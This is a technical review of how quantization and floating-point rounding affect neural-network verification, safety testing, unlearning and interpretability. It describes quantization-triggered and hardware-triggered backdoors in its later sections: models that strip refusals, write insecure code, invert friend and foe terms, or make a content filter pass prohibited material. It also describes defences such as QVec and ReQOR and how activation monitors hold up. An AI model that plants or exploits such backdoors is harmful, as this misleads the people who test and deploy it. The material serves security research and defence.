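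The same paper proves that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard when bit-vector formulas describe the property. Verification in real arithmetic with linear properties is NP-complete. In an NP problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a counterexample. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

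The proof translates logical puzzles of the form "is there an x such that for every y …" into networks. For a puzzle with k "for every" variables, the network uses numbers 2^k bits wide, with one bit for each combination of those variables' values. Writing down the width takes only about k binary digits, so the description of the problem stays short. With k = 40, however, a single number would fill 137 gigabytes. Hardware uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the theorem has little bearing on how hard it is to verify an actual quantized network.

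Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) confirm this in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. For a network whose weights are already in a fixed format, verification is NP-complete, whether the property is linear or uses bit-vector logic. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only if the bit-width is a separate input, written in binary, and the property uses bit-vector logic. Both conditions are necessary, although Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to quantization and Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer property language.

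Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. This is too optimistic as a guide to running times, because two NP-complete problems can take vastly different times to solve in practice. According to Henzinger and colleagues, quantized networks are harder to verify partly because a fixed-point ReLU is a staircase with a step for every output code, whereas an ordinary ReLU consists of two straight lines, which suit linear programming.

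### Why fixed point is easier than floating point

Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so one bound on rounding error applies to every value, whereas a floating-point analysis must also track magnitudes. The 2026 error analysis in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* bounds the error from each rounding by 2^-f, where f is the number of fractional bits, provided that nothing overflows. Rounding to nearest halves this bound.

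Overflow is easy to rule out in advance. A product of two B-bit numbers needs at most 2B bits, and summing k products needs about log₂ k more. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) sizes its bit vectors this way. For 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, 26 bits are enough. The sum is then exact, and each neuron rounds only once, when it shifts the result back to the short format.

Alsmann and colleagues also note that in fixed-point addition, each bit of the result depends only on the matching bits of the inputs and a carry from the position below, but floating-point addition first has to align the two numbers, so a bit of the result can depend on bits many places away. The exact complexity of verification with bit-vector properties is still unknown for floating-point formats with an unlimited exponent width.

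A known rounding error also allows a faster method that does not track every bit. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) represents each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons can share these unknowns, which preserves the relationships between their values. When rounding could go more than one way, the analysis adds a new unknown with coefficient one half. If the input stays within the range of one integer code, the output is constant and adds no error.

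They compared this with the symbolic analysis in an earlier tool, QEBVerif, on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The plain version of their method was about 300 times faster on average. A version with extra constraints gave error bounds 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's at the two smallest input ranges, but QEBVerif's were narrower at larger ones. Both methods trade exactness for speed by bounding the difference between the original and quantized networks.

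### Verifying the program in C

Another approach is to write the network as an ordinary C program and check it with a general software verifier, which already has rules for floating-point operations. Rounding can change the behavior of even a single activation function. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but in float32 it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x, because the denominator is rounded up.

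In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 examples ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property to be verified is true in 450 examples and false in 462. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per example.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
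|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the examples and answered 3% wrongly. Most errors were false alarms, which waste time but do not create false guarantees. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it declared unsafe programs safe. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, though they ran the released version without changes.

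Many false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose exact results the C standard leaves to each implementation. Adding the source code of one mathematical library eliminated nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected examples.

The verifiers also had trouble with larger networks. On average, they solved 42% of the single-layer examples, which had at most ten inputs. The largest networks for which any verifier gave a correct answer came from reinforcement learning and had two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC answered 80 of these 296 examples correctly, and the other seven verifiers answered none correctly. Some of CBMC's correct answers may have been lucky, since 28% of its "unsafe" verdicts across the benchmark were wrong. On one set of small networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 examples, mostly those with layers of four neurons. By comparison, verifiers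 that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

The benchmark's answers are not all certain, because 125 of the "safe" ones come from verifiers that assume real arithmetic. The researchers could check the "unsafe" answers from the same source by running the counterexamples in C, and they discarded 2 of 208 examples for which no counterexample still worked.

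Progress since then has been uneven. Pre-2024 versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers on the benchmark because of a bug in one of their algorithms that an earlier version of the benchmark exposed. The 2025 version solved 231 examples with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

### Constraint solvers and proof assistants

Constraint programming keeps a range for every variable and repeatedly removes values that cannot satisfy the constraints. Tsao and Talbot built JET, a solver of this kind that runs on GPUs and rounds every range outward. It narrows the ranges forwards from the inputs and backwards from the property, then splits the input region in two and repeats. If it rules out a violation in every part, the network is safe.

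In a test on nine problems with a five-minute limit, JET found two counterexamples and timed out on the other seven, so it proved no network safe. With its attack search switched off, α,β-CROWN reported two unsafe networks as safe on a CPU, and PyRAT did the same on a GPU. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds soundly, finished only one problem. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to floating-point errors, although the test did not rule out other bugs. JET rounds outward, so its results are sound for the real-arithmetic model but not necessarily for the deployed network.

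Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check each step of a proof with a small trusted program. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once in Lean and then interprets it with real numbers, intervals or float32. The float32 version is a bit-level model of the float32 standard. The paper proves that each basic operation in this model returns the correctly rounded real-number result, unless the operation overflows or produces "not a number".

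This model runs very slowly. One step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the exact Lean model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The verified examples are also small. In one, Lean certified 318 of 360 images for a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits. On a set of 30 MNIST problems, Lean proved 6 safe, while an unverified GPU program classified 13 as safe. Those Lean checks also used its fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose correctness was assumed without proof.

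Tools for closing this gap are appearing. *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean and cites new logical models of floating point in Lean itself. The error bound that Murray proved in Rocq doesn't require simulating each operation, so it remains usable on larger networks.

### What an exact proof depends on

A proof about a program's exact floating-point behavior applies to one sequence of operations. A compiler can change that sequence by fusing a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. GPU kernels can also change the result, so George and colleagues leave GPU code out of their proofs and explicitly assume that it matches the Lean model, including the order in which it adds numbers.

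Integer networks avoid much of this problem. If the sums cannot overflow, a proof remains valid on any device that uses the same codes, shifts and clamping limits, regardless of the order in which it adds. Exact verification is therefore most practical for small integer networks on embedded devices, where a classifier with tens of thousands of parameters may be enough. None of these tools can handle a network close to the size of a large language model running on GPUs. An error bound that covers every summation order is more realistic for such a model, if the number format is precise enough for the bound to be useful.

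## Does a check made at full precision cover the quantized model?

Exact verification cannot yet handle a large language model on a GPU, so developers rely on tests. They count how often the model refuses harmful requests, or check whether it still recalls text it was supposed to forget. They usually test a 16-bit version, while many users run a 4-bit copy made by someone else. The test results apply to that copy only if quantization preserves the tested behaviour.

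### Refusals after ordinary quantization

Developers often assume that a quantized model is still safe if its general quality scores have held up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 versions of six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. Eleven versions were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. Others used GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, at seven levels of precision. Every version received the same harmful requests, and three automatic scores measured the quality of its other output.

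In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, even though its main quality score rose by 8 points. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The size of the fall depends on how one counts refusals. When a language model judged the answers, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%, but no human checked the labels.

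Some 4-bit versions kept their refusals in Kadadekar's results. With Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF setting, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six models. Q4_K_M uses about 5 bits per weight, including scale factors, compared with about 4.5 for a typical AWQ version, but the extra bits do not fully explain the difference in refusals.

While a model writes, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens. Servers often store this cache in a short format, which can also affect refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that an FP8 cache in vLLM, a normal production setting, flipped 30.3% of a Qwen model's refusals. For Llama 3.1, the rate was only 1.7% even with a 3-bit cache.

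### Evidence that safety can survive or increase

Other audits found smaller changes or changes in the opposite direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues found that moderate 4-bit quantization can preserve or improve a model's trustworthiness.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that safety behaviour changed in both directions after quantization among three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In another, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around its safety training) without being given the start of an answer.

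With the forced start, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test, but it complied with only 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at detecting harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

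Kadadekar, by contrast, found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often after quantization with AWQ or GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and 4-bit methods, so both results can be right.

Kaya also tested whether any change of this size to the weights would have the same effect. Adding random noise, or the real rounding errors in shuffled positions, moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the effect. Applying half of each error reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 for the full error. The direction of the change therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, and a bound on their size would not predict it.

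The number of bits did not predict these shifts either. Q4_K_M caused no shift in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, while another format with the same 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant after a forced start. MXFP4 reduced the accuracy of Qwen's predictions more than any other format in the main comparison, but caused no shift on that test. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each quantized version with its original.

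### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records or copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit quantization can undo it. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

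The table shows how well the models could reproduce passages from the Harry Potter novels word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each unlearning method combines a technique for forgetting the novels, either gradient ascent (GA) or negative preference optimization (NPO), with a technique for preserving other knowledge, either GDR or KLR. GDR continues ordinary training on texts the model should retain, and KLR keeps the model's predictions on those texts close to the original model's.

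| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantization did not raise the score of the model that was never trained on the novels, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text in some form that the full-precision test did not detect.

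The evidence is weaker for a second collection, which consists of BBC news articles. After 4-bit quantization, a model retrained without the articles scored 18.5 for word-for-word recall and 36.0 on questions about them, while the model unlearned using GA with GDR scored 25.0 and 50.1. A model that never read the articles can therefore show part of what looks like recovered knowledge. For this collection, AWQ and GPTQ gave almost the same results as simple rounding.

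### Why small edits disappear

Unlearning usually makes very small changes to the weights, because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that standard unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 10^-5 or less, while ordinary training of large models uses rates above 10^-4.

If the quantization step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14, both values round to 0.1, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to most weights, quantizing the unlearned model gives nearly the same result as quantizing the original.

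Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. They calculate a step of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. They state that an edit must exceed 12.5 to show up at 4 bits, which is true only for a weight in the middle of its rounding interval. A weight near the edge can cross into the next interval after a tiny edit.

If the weights are spread evenly within their intervals, moving each weight by 1% of the 4-bit step changes the codes of about 1% of the weights. At 8 bits the step is one sixteenth as large, so the same edit changes about 16% of the codes. This helps explain why the unlearning survived 8-bit quantization.

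Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation, compatible with the first. In their plots, the loss that measures forgetting changes steeply around the unlearned weights, while the loss on the texts the model should remember is much flatter. Shifting the weights by the size of a rounding error can therefore undo the forgetting while leaving other knowledge mostly intact.

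### Attempts to make unlearning last

SURE, a remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, makes larger edits in fewer places. It raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Combined with GA and KLR, it reduced the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. Combined with GA and GDR, it reduced the model's score on a test of general factual questions from 6.7 to zero.

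*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates its edits in selected layers, and reports that more of the edits cross a 4-bit rounding boundary as a result. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) makes its edits through low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices trained separately from the original weights.

Wang and colleagues instead imitate rounding during unlearning, in the weights that forgetting is most sensitive to. On the news articles, their version of GA with GDR scored 21.1 for word-for-word recall and 28.3 for knowledge after 4-bit quantization, roughly the level of a model that never saw the articles. But unlearning had still damaged knowledge that the model should have kept. Its score for that knowledge was 32.8, close to the 34.2 of the ordinary unlearned model at full precision but well below the 46.5 of the quantized retrained model.

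Some methods seem to avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorization of the novels and the news articles at 4 bits. Quantization can also damage knowledge instead of restoring it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) benchmarked 150 unlearned models and found that some measures of remaining knowledge fell in many of them after 4-bit quantization.

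Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, argue for a three-way conflict between forgetting, usefulness and robustness to 4-bit rounding, since none of the methods they tested achieved all three. Their own method kept the unwanted knowledge suppressed at 4 bits, but the model's accuracy on material it should have remembered fell to about 5%. Their evidence is weaker than that of the other studies because they simulated the rounding of low-rank adapters and did not see the same recovery of unwanted knowledge when they merged the adapters into the model before quantizing it. Their simulated 8-bit rounding also gave every method a score of exactly zero, including some that had forgotten almost nothing at 16 bits, which looks more like a fault in the simulation than evidence that 8-bit quantization is harmless.

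### Why full-precision tests cannot exclude a backdoor

The changes so far were accidental, but someone can also cause them deliberately. The two small models A and B from the start gave different outputs on some inputs but became identical after quantization. Suppose that A and the shared quantized model behave harmfully, but B does not. Anyone who tests B at full precision will find nothing wrong, yet quantizing B makes it harmful.

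*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that full-precision models can behave differently even if they round to the same quantized model. A full-precision test examines only one of those models, so no such test, however thorough, can establish how the quantized model behaves.

Harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization is called a quantization-conditioned backdoor. In image classifiers, the behaviour usually also needs a trigger, such as a small pattern in the image, but in language models quantization alone can be enough to cause it.

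### From image classifiers to language models

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) was among the first papers to demonstrate such an attack, on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) tested this attack on ResNet-18, a small classifier. After 8-bit quantization, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 98% of images with the trigger and was still 90% accurate on ordinary images.

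Egashira and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024. Their backdoors made a quantized model insert a chosen phrase, refuse harmless requests or write insecure code. Yang and colleagues report that the phrase appeared in 0.07% of a Gemma model's answers at full precision and in 92.9% after 8-bit quantization. In a code-writing model, the share of secure programs fell from 49% to 2.7%. That model's scores on ordinary programming tests rose slightly, so a quality check would not have revealed the problem.

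In 2025, Egashira and colleagues showed that GGUF was also vulnerable, despite its more complicated rounding. *AGENTQ* (2026) extended the threat to agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reports results for three of these backdoor attacks on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Under the attack designed to remove safety behaviour, the quantized models complied with 78% to 92% of harmful requests. At full precision they complied with at most 15%, and usually with less than 5%.

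An attacker who controls only a low-rank adapter, not the whole model, can also exploit quantization. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that behaves normally with a trusted 16-bit model but changes certain decisions when the owner quantizes that model. For example, a content filter can start to label prohibited material as safe. The attacker does not need to know which quantization settings the owner will use.

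### Friend and foe in translation

Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models on synthetic military messages in English and Ukrainian. The backdoor swapped the terms for friendly and hostile forces. The INT8 method they used keeps unusually large values in 16 bits, and NF4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. A higher BLEU score means that a translation matches a reference more closely.

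| Model | Version | Friend-foe terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | FP16 | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | INT8 | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | NF4 | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | FP16 | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | INT8 | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | NF4 | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The result shows that such an attack is possible, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on real messages. A language model wrote the test sentences from templates, and Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences' repetitive wording may have made the backdoor easier to plant. BLEU also fell by 2 to 6 points after quantization, a drop that a careful comparison of the full-precision and quantized versions might reveal.

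The backdoors did not transfer reliably between quantization methods. In a separate test, Dardini and colleagues aimed the attack at INT8 and then quantized the models to three 4-bit formats instead. For NLLB-200, the inversion rate fell from 84% under INT8 to 46% under NF4 and 5% under the other two. For M2M100, it fell from 86% to between 5% and 7% under all three. An attacker who does not know how users will quantize the model may therefore fail, but a defender cannot count on this.

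Dardini and colleagues also planted a political slant in two small language models. After quantization, an automatic classifier scored the models 0.22 to 0.33 further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift is relative to their scores at full precision, so the experiment does not show that the unquantized models were politically neutral.

### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

A backdoor can also exploit differences between machines, with no change to the weights after testing. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen image received different labels on two GPUs. The top two classes have almost equal scores for that image, so the order in which each GPU adds numbers can decide the label. The networks built to mislead verifiers relied on similar differences.

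Möller and colleagues tested three classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU setups, in float32, float16 and bfloat16. In float32, at least 94% of attack attempts succeeded for every pair of setups, with one exception. One classifier gave bit-identical results on an A100 and on a virtual partition of an A100, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

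Attacks succeeded at a high rate in float32, even though float32 greatly reduced differences between runs in the language-model experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Float32 makes accidental near-ties between classes much less likely to matter, but an attacker can deliberately make the top class's lead small enough for float32 rounding errors to change the result.

These backdoors are much narrower than those triggered by quantization, because each one affects a particular image the attacker chose in advance. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images in one model, and the attack became ineffective with more images.

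### Removing quantization backdoors

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called QVec, based on task arithmetic, a technique that adds or removes behaviour by adding or subtracting the difference between two sets of weights. Let W be the full-precision weights and Q(W) the quantized ones. The change made by quantization is

δ = Q(W) − W.

QVec subtracts a positive multiple of this change, αδ, before quantizing, so the user runs Q(W − αδ) instead of Q(W).

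Subtracting αδ from a weight multiplies its distance from the grid value it would have rounded to by 1 + α. If α = 1 and the step is 0.1, every weight with a rounding error above 0.025 gets a new code. For example, Model B's weight of −0.27 becomes −0.24 and rounds to −0.2 instead of −0.3. The backdoor depends on the original codes, so changing many of them tends to disable it. But −0.2 is further from −0.27 than −0.3 is, which may explain why the defence can also reduce the model's accuracy.

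In the Gemma model with the planted phrase, QVec reduced the phrase's frequency from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same as at full precision. In the code-writing model, it raised the share of secure programs from 2.7% to 77%. It worked less well against unnecessary refusals under one 4-bit format, reducing the rate from 60.7% to 10.3%, compared with 2.4% at full precision. On one 4-bit image classifier, up to 18% of attacks still worked.

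Seo and colleagues compared QVec with several other defences, including their own, ReQOR. One adds Gaussian noise to all the weights. FlipGuard alters weights with large rounding errors, and QuantGuard optimizes whether each weight rounds up or down. ReQOR runs harmless text through the quantized model and compares each quantized layer's output with what the full-precision layer would have produced. It then adds a correction along the directions in which the two outputs differ most.

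The table covers Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The third column gives the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests across all combinations of model and attack. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a knowledge test, relative to the undefended quantized model.

| Defence | Uses attack results to choose settings | Highest compliance rate | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
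| None | – | 91.7% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 10^-3 | Yes | 5.6% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | Yes | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | Yes | 30.7% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | No | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, full version | No | 3.8% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

QVec did much more damage here than in most of Yang and colleagues' own tests. Plain noise was about as effective and did less damage, but it is unreliable in other settings. Yang and colleagues found that 97% of attacks on a 4-bit image classifier still worked after they added noise.

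The second column matters because a defender usually does not know whether there is an attack, or what it is. With QVec, for instance, a defender can choose α by accuracy alone, but needs examples of the attack to choose the value that best suppresses a backdoor.

ReQOR improves the model's MMLU score because it restores part of the original computation. A smaller version that corrects 32 directions per layer adds about 3.2% to the model's memory use. The method relies on the full-precision model being harmless, so it would preserve a backdoor already active in that model.

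Most of these defences were designed for attacks like those of Egashira and colleagues. When Seo and colleagues tried a newer attack based on a few unusually large weights, the earlier defences largely failed, while ReQOR remained effective. The earlier failures are a reason for caution about any defence, because an attacker who knows how it works can look for a way around it.

### Testing the version that runs

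The most direct precaution is to test the quantized model itself. Li and colleagues recommend running the same inputs through the model before and after quantization, using the settings intended for deployment, and repeating the comparison whenever those settings change. This should catch a large accidental loss of refusals or the return of unlearned text. It should also catch a backdoor as broad as the one in the translation models, if the test includes sentences about friendly and hostile forces.

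Small changes are harder to interpret. Even 8-bit versions, which barely change a model's average predictions, changed the harmful-or-harmless label on 3% to 10% of prompts in Kaya's forced-start test. Roughly as many labels changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall rate stayed about the same. A single changed answer is weak evidence that quantization has reduced safety, and a tester should compare rates over many prompts. With 400 prompts, Kaya's estimate of the 10.3-point fall in Llama's compliance had a 95% interval from 6.2 to 14.0 points, so a change of two or three points would be difficult to detect with a test of that size.

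A test can also miss rare harmful behaviour. If a backdoor affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no affected inputs. If it affects only one image chosen by the attacker, random testing will almost certainly miss it.

Users can quantize an open-weight model in many ways, and a clean result for one 4-bit format is weak evidence about another, as the results for the translation models showed. Publishers can reduce this risk by releasing quantized weights that they have tested. Those tests cover the weights that users load, unless users quantize the model again, but they don't cover every GPU on which the weights might run.

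## Do interpretability findings carry over to lower precision?

Interpretability researchers study what a network's activations represent and how the network uses them, usually in a 16-bit or 32-bit model. Developers can build safety tools on their findings, such as a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags dangerous requests. If the model then runs at 4 bits, its activations change, and the classifier may misread them.

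### Rounding and the coordinates of the residual stream

One assumption from the real-arithmetic theory has held up well in floating point. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes information from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector through one set of weight matrices and writes to it through another. In real arithmetic, rotating the vector and adjusting all these matrices to match doesn't change the function the model computes, so the individual coordinates should have no special meaning.

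Real models seemed to contradict this, because Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested finite precision as the cause. Floating-point sums lose digits when they mix large and small numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in separate coordinates.

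Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this explanation on a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The model's normalization step depended slightly on the choice of coordinates, so they replaced it with one that did not, but the outliers remained. They then applied a random rotation to the trained model. This changes nearly every number the computer rounds, yet the average increase in test loss was much smaller than the differences between models trained from different random starting weights.

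Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they also trained models with random rotations built in. In one model, every read from the residual stream and every write to it used a different rotation. These models learned as well as the ordinary one.

Elhage and colleagues detected outliers using kurtosis, which measures how often a set of numbers contains extreme values and doesn't require choosing a cutoff. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 3 for the coordinates of a high-dimensional vector pointing in a random direction. It was far higher in the ordinary model, but almost exactly 3 in the residual streams of the rotated models. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own calculations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that finite precision was not the main cause of the outliers, though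 they did not consider the evidence fully conclusive.

They suspected Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step follows the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

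Later experiments on a 12-million-parameter model support this explanation. Training with Adam produced an excess kurtosis of more than 100. Gradient descent with momentum reached the same loss with no excess kurtosis, but took about 16 times as many steps.

The theory was therefore right about the function the network computes, but it left out the training process. This conclusion applies to ordinary floating-point formats, not to every form of quantization. At 4 bits, the choice of coordinates can matter a great deal. Suppose a vector's largest coordinate is 20 and a single 4-bit scale covers the whole vector. The step is then 20/7, or about 2.9, and every value between -1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero. A random rotation would spread the outlier over all 1,280 coordinates, at about 0.56 each, which allows a much smaller step.

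### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a model's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. Researchers use these features to explain, audit or steer a model's behaviour.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether SAE features survive when a model's weights are rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on the same text, then passed both sets of activations through the same SAE. Duan never retrained the SAE, so any change in a feature came from the model.

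For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two models across all tokens. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, a feature's activity in one model accounts for 81% of the variance in the other, and at 0.7 for only 49%. The table covers features active on more than one token in 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

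| Weights | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its active features degraded. Anyone choosing by perplexity alone would have preferred the INT7 version to the original. In a second test with more context, perplexity improved at INT6 too, where only about half the features survived.

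These improvements may not occur in normal use. Before quantization, Gemma's perplexity was 459 in the first test and 46 in the second. Both are very high for a model of this size, so something in the setup probably hurt its performance. The same problem could have affected the activations in the feature test.

The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at INT6, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the measurement adds no drift.

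Features that activate strongly survived best. When Duan ranked Gemma's features by their highest activation, 92% of the top quarter survived at INT6, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Duan's explanation is that rounding disturbs all the activations, which masks weak features first. Deleting the smallest weights instead of rounding harmed largely the same features, which fits this explanation.

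Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) report more encouraging results in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They deleted half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on the original models worked almost as well on the reduced models as SAEs trained specifically for them. However, Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization, and many of their measures, such as average reconstruction error, can stay nearly the same while individual features change.

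Duan's results are a good reason to recheck individual features after quantization, but the INT4 figures probably overstate the damage in a typical 4-bit model. Duan used simple rounding with one scale for each row of weights, while common 4-bit methods give each smaller group of weights its own scale or adjust the rounding to limit errors. Duan also did not test whether a degraded feature would lead an auditor to a wrong conclusion or make steering fail.

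### Activation monitors

A linear probe is simpler than an SAE. It computes a weighted sum of a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Probes add little running time, so developers can use them to monitor a deployed model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained probes on the bfloat16 versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to modified versions of the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

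| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
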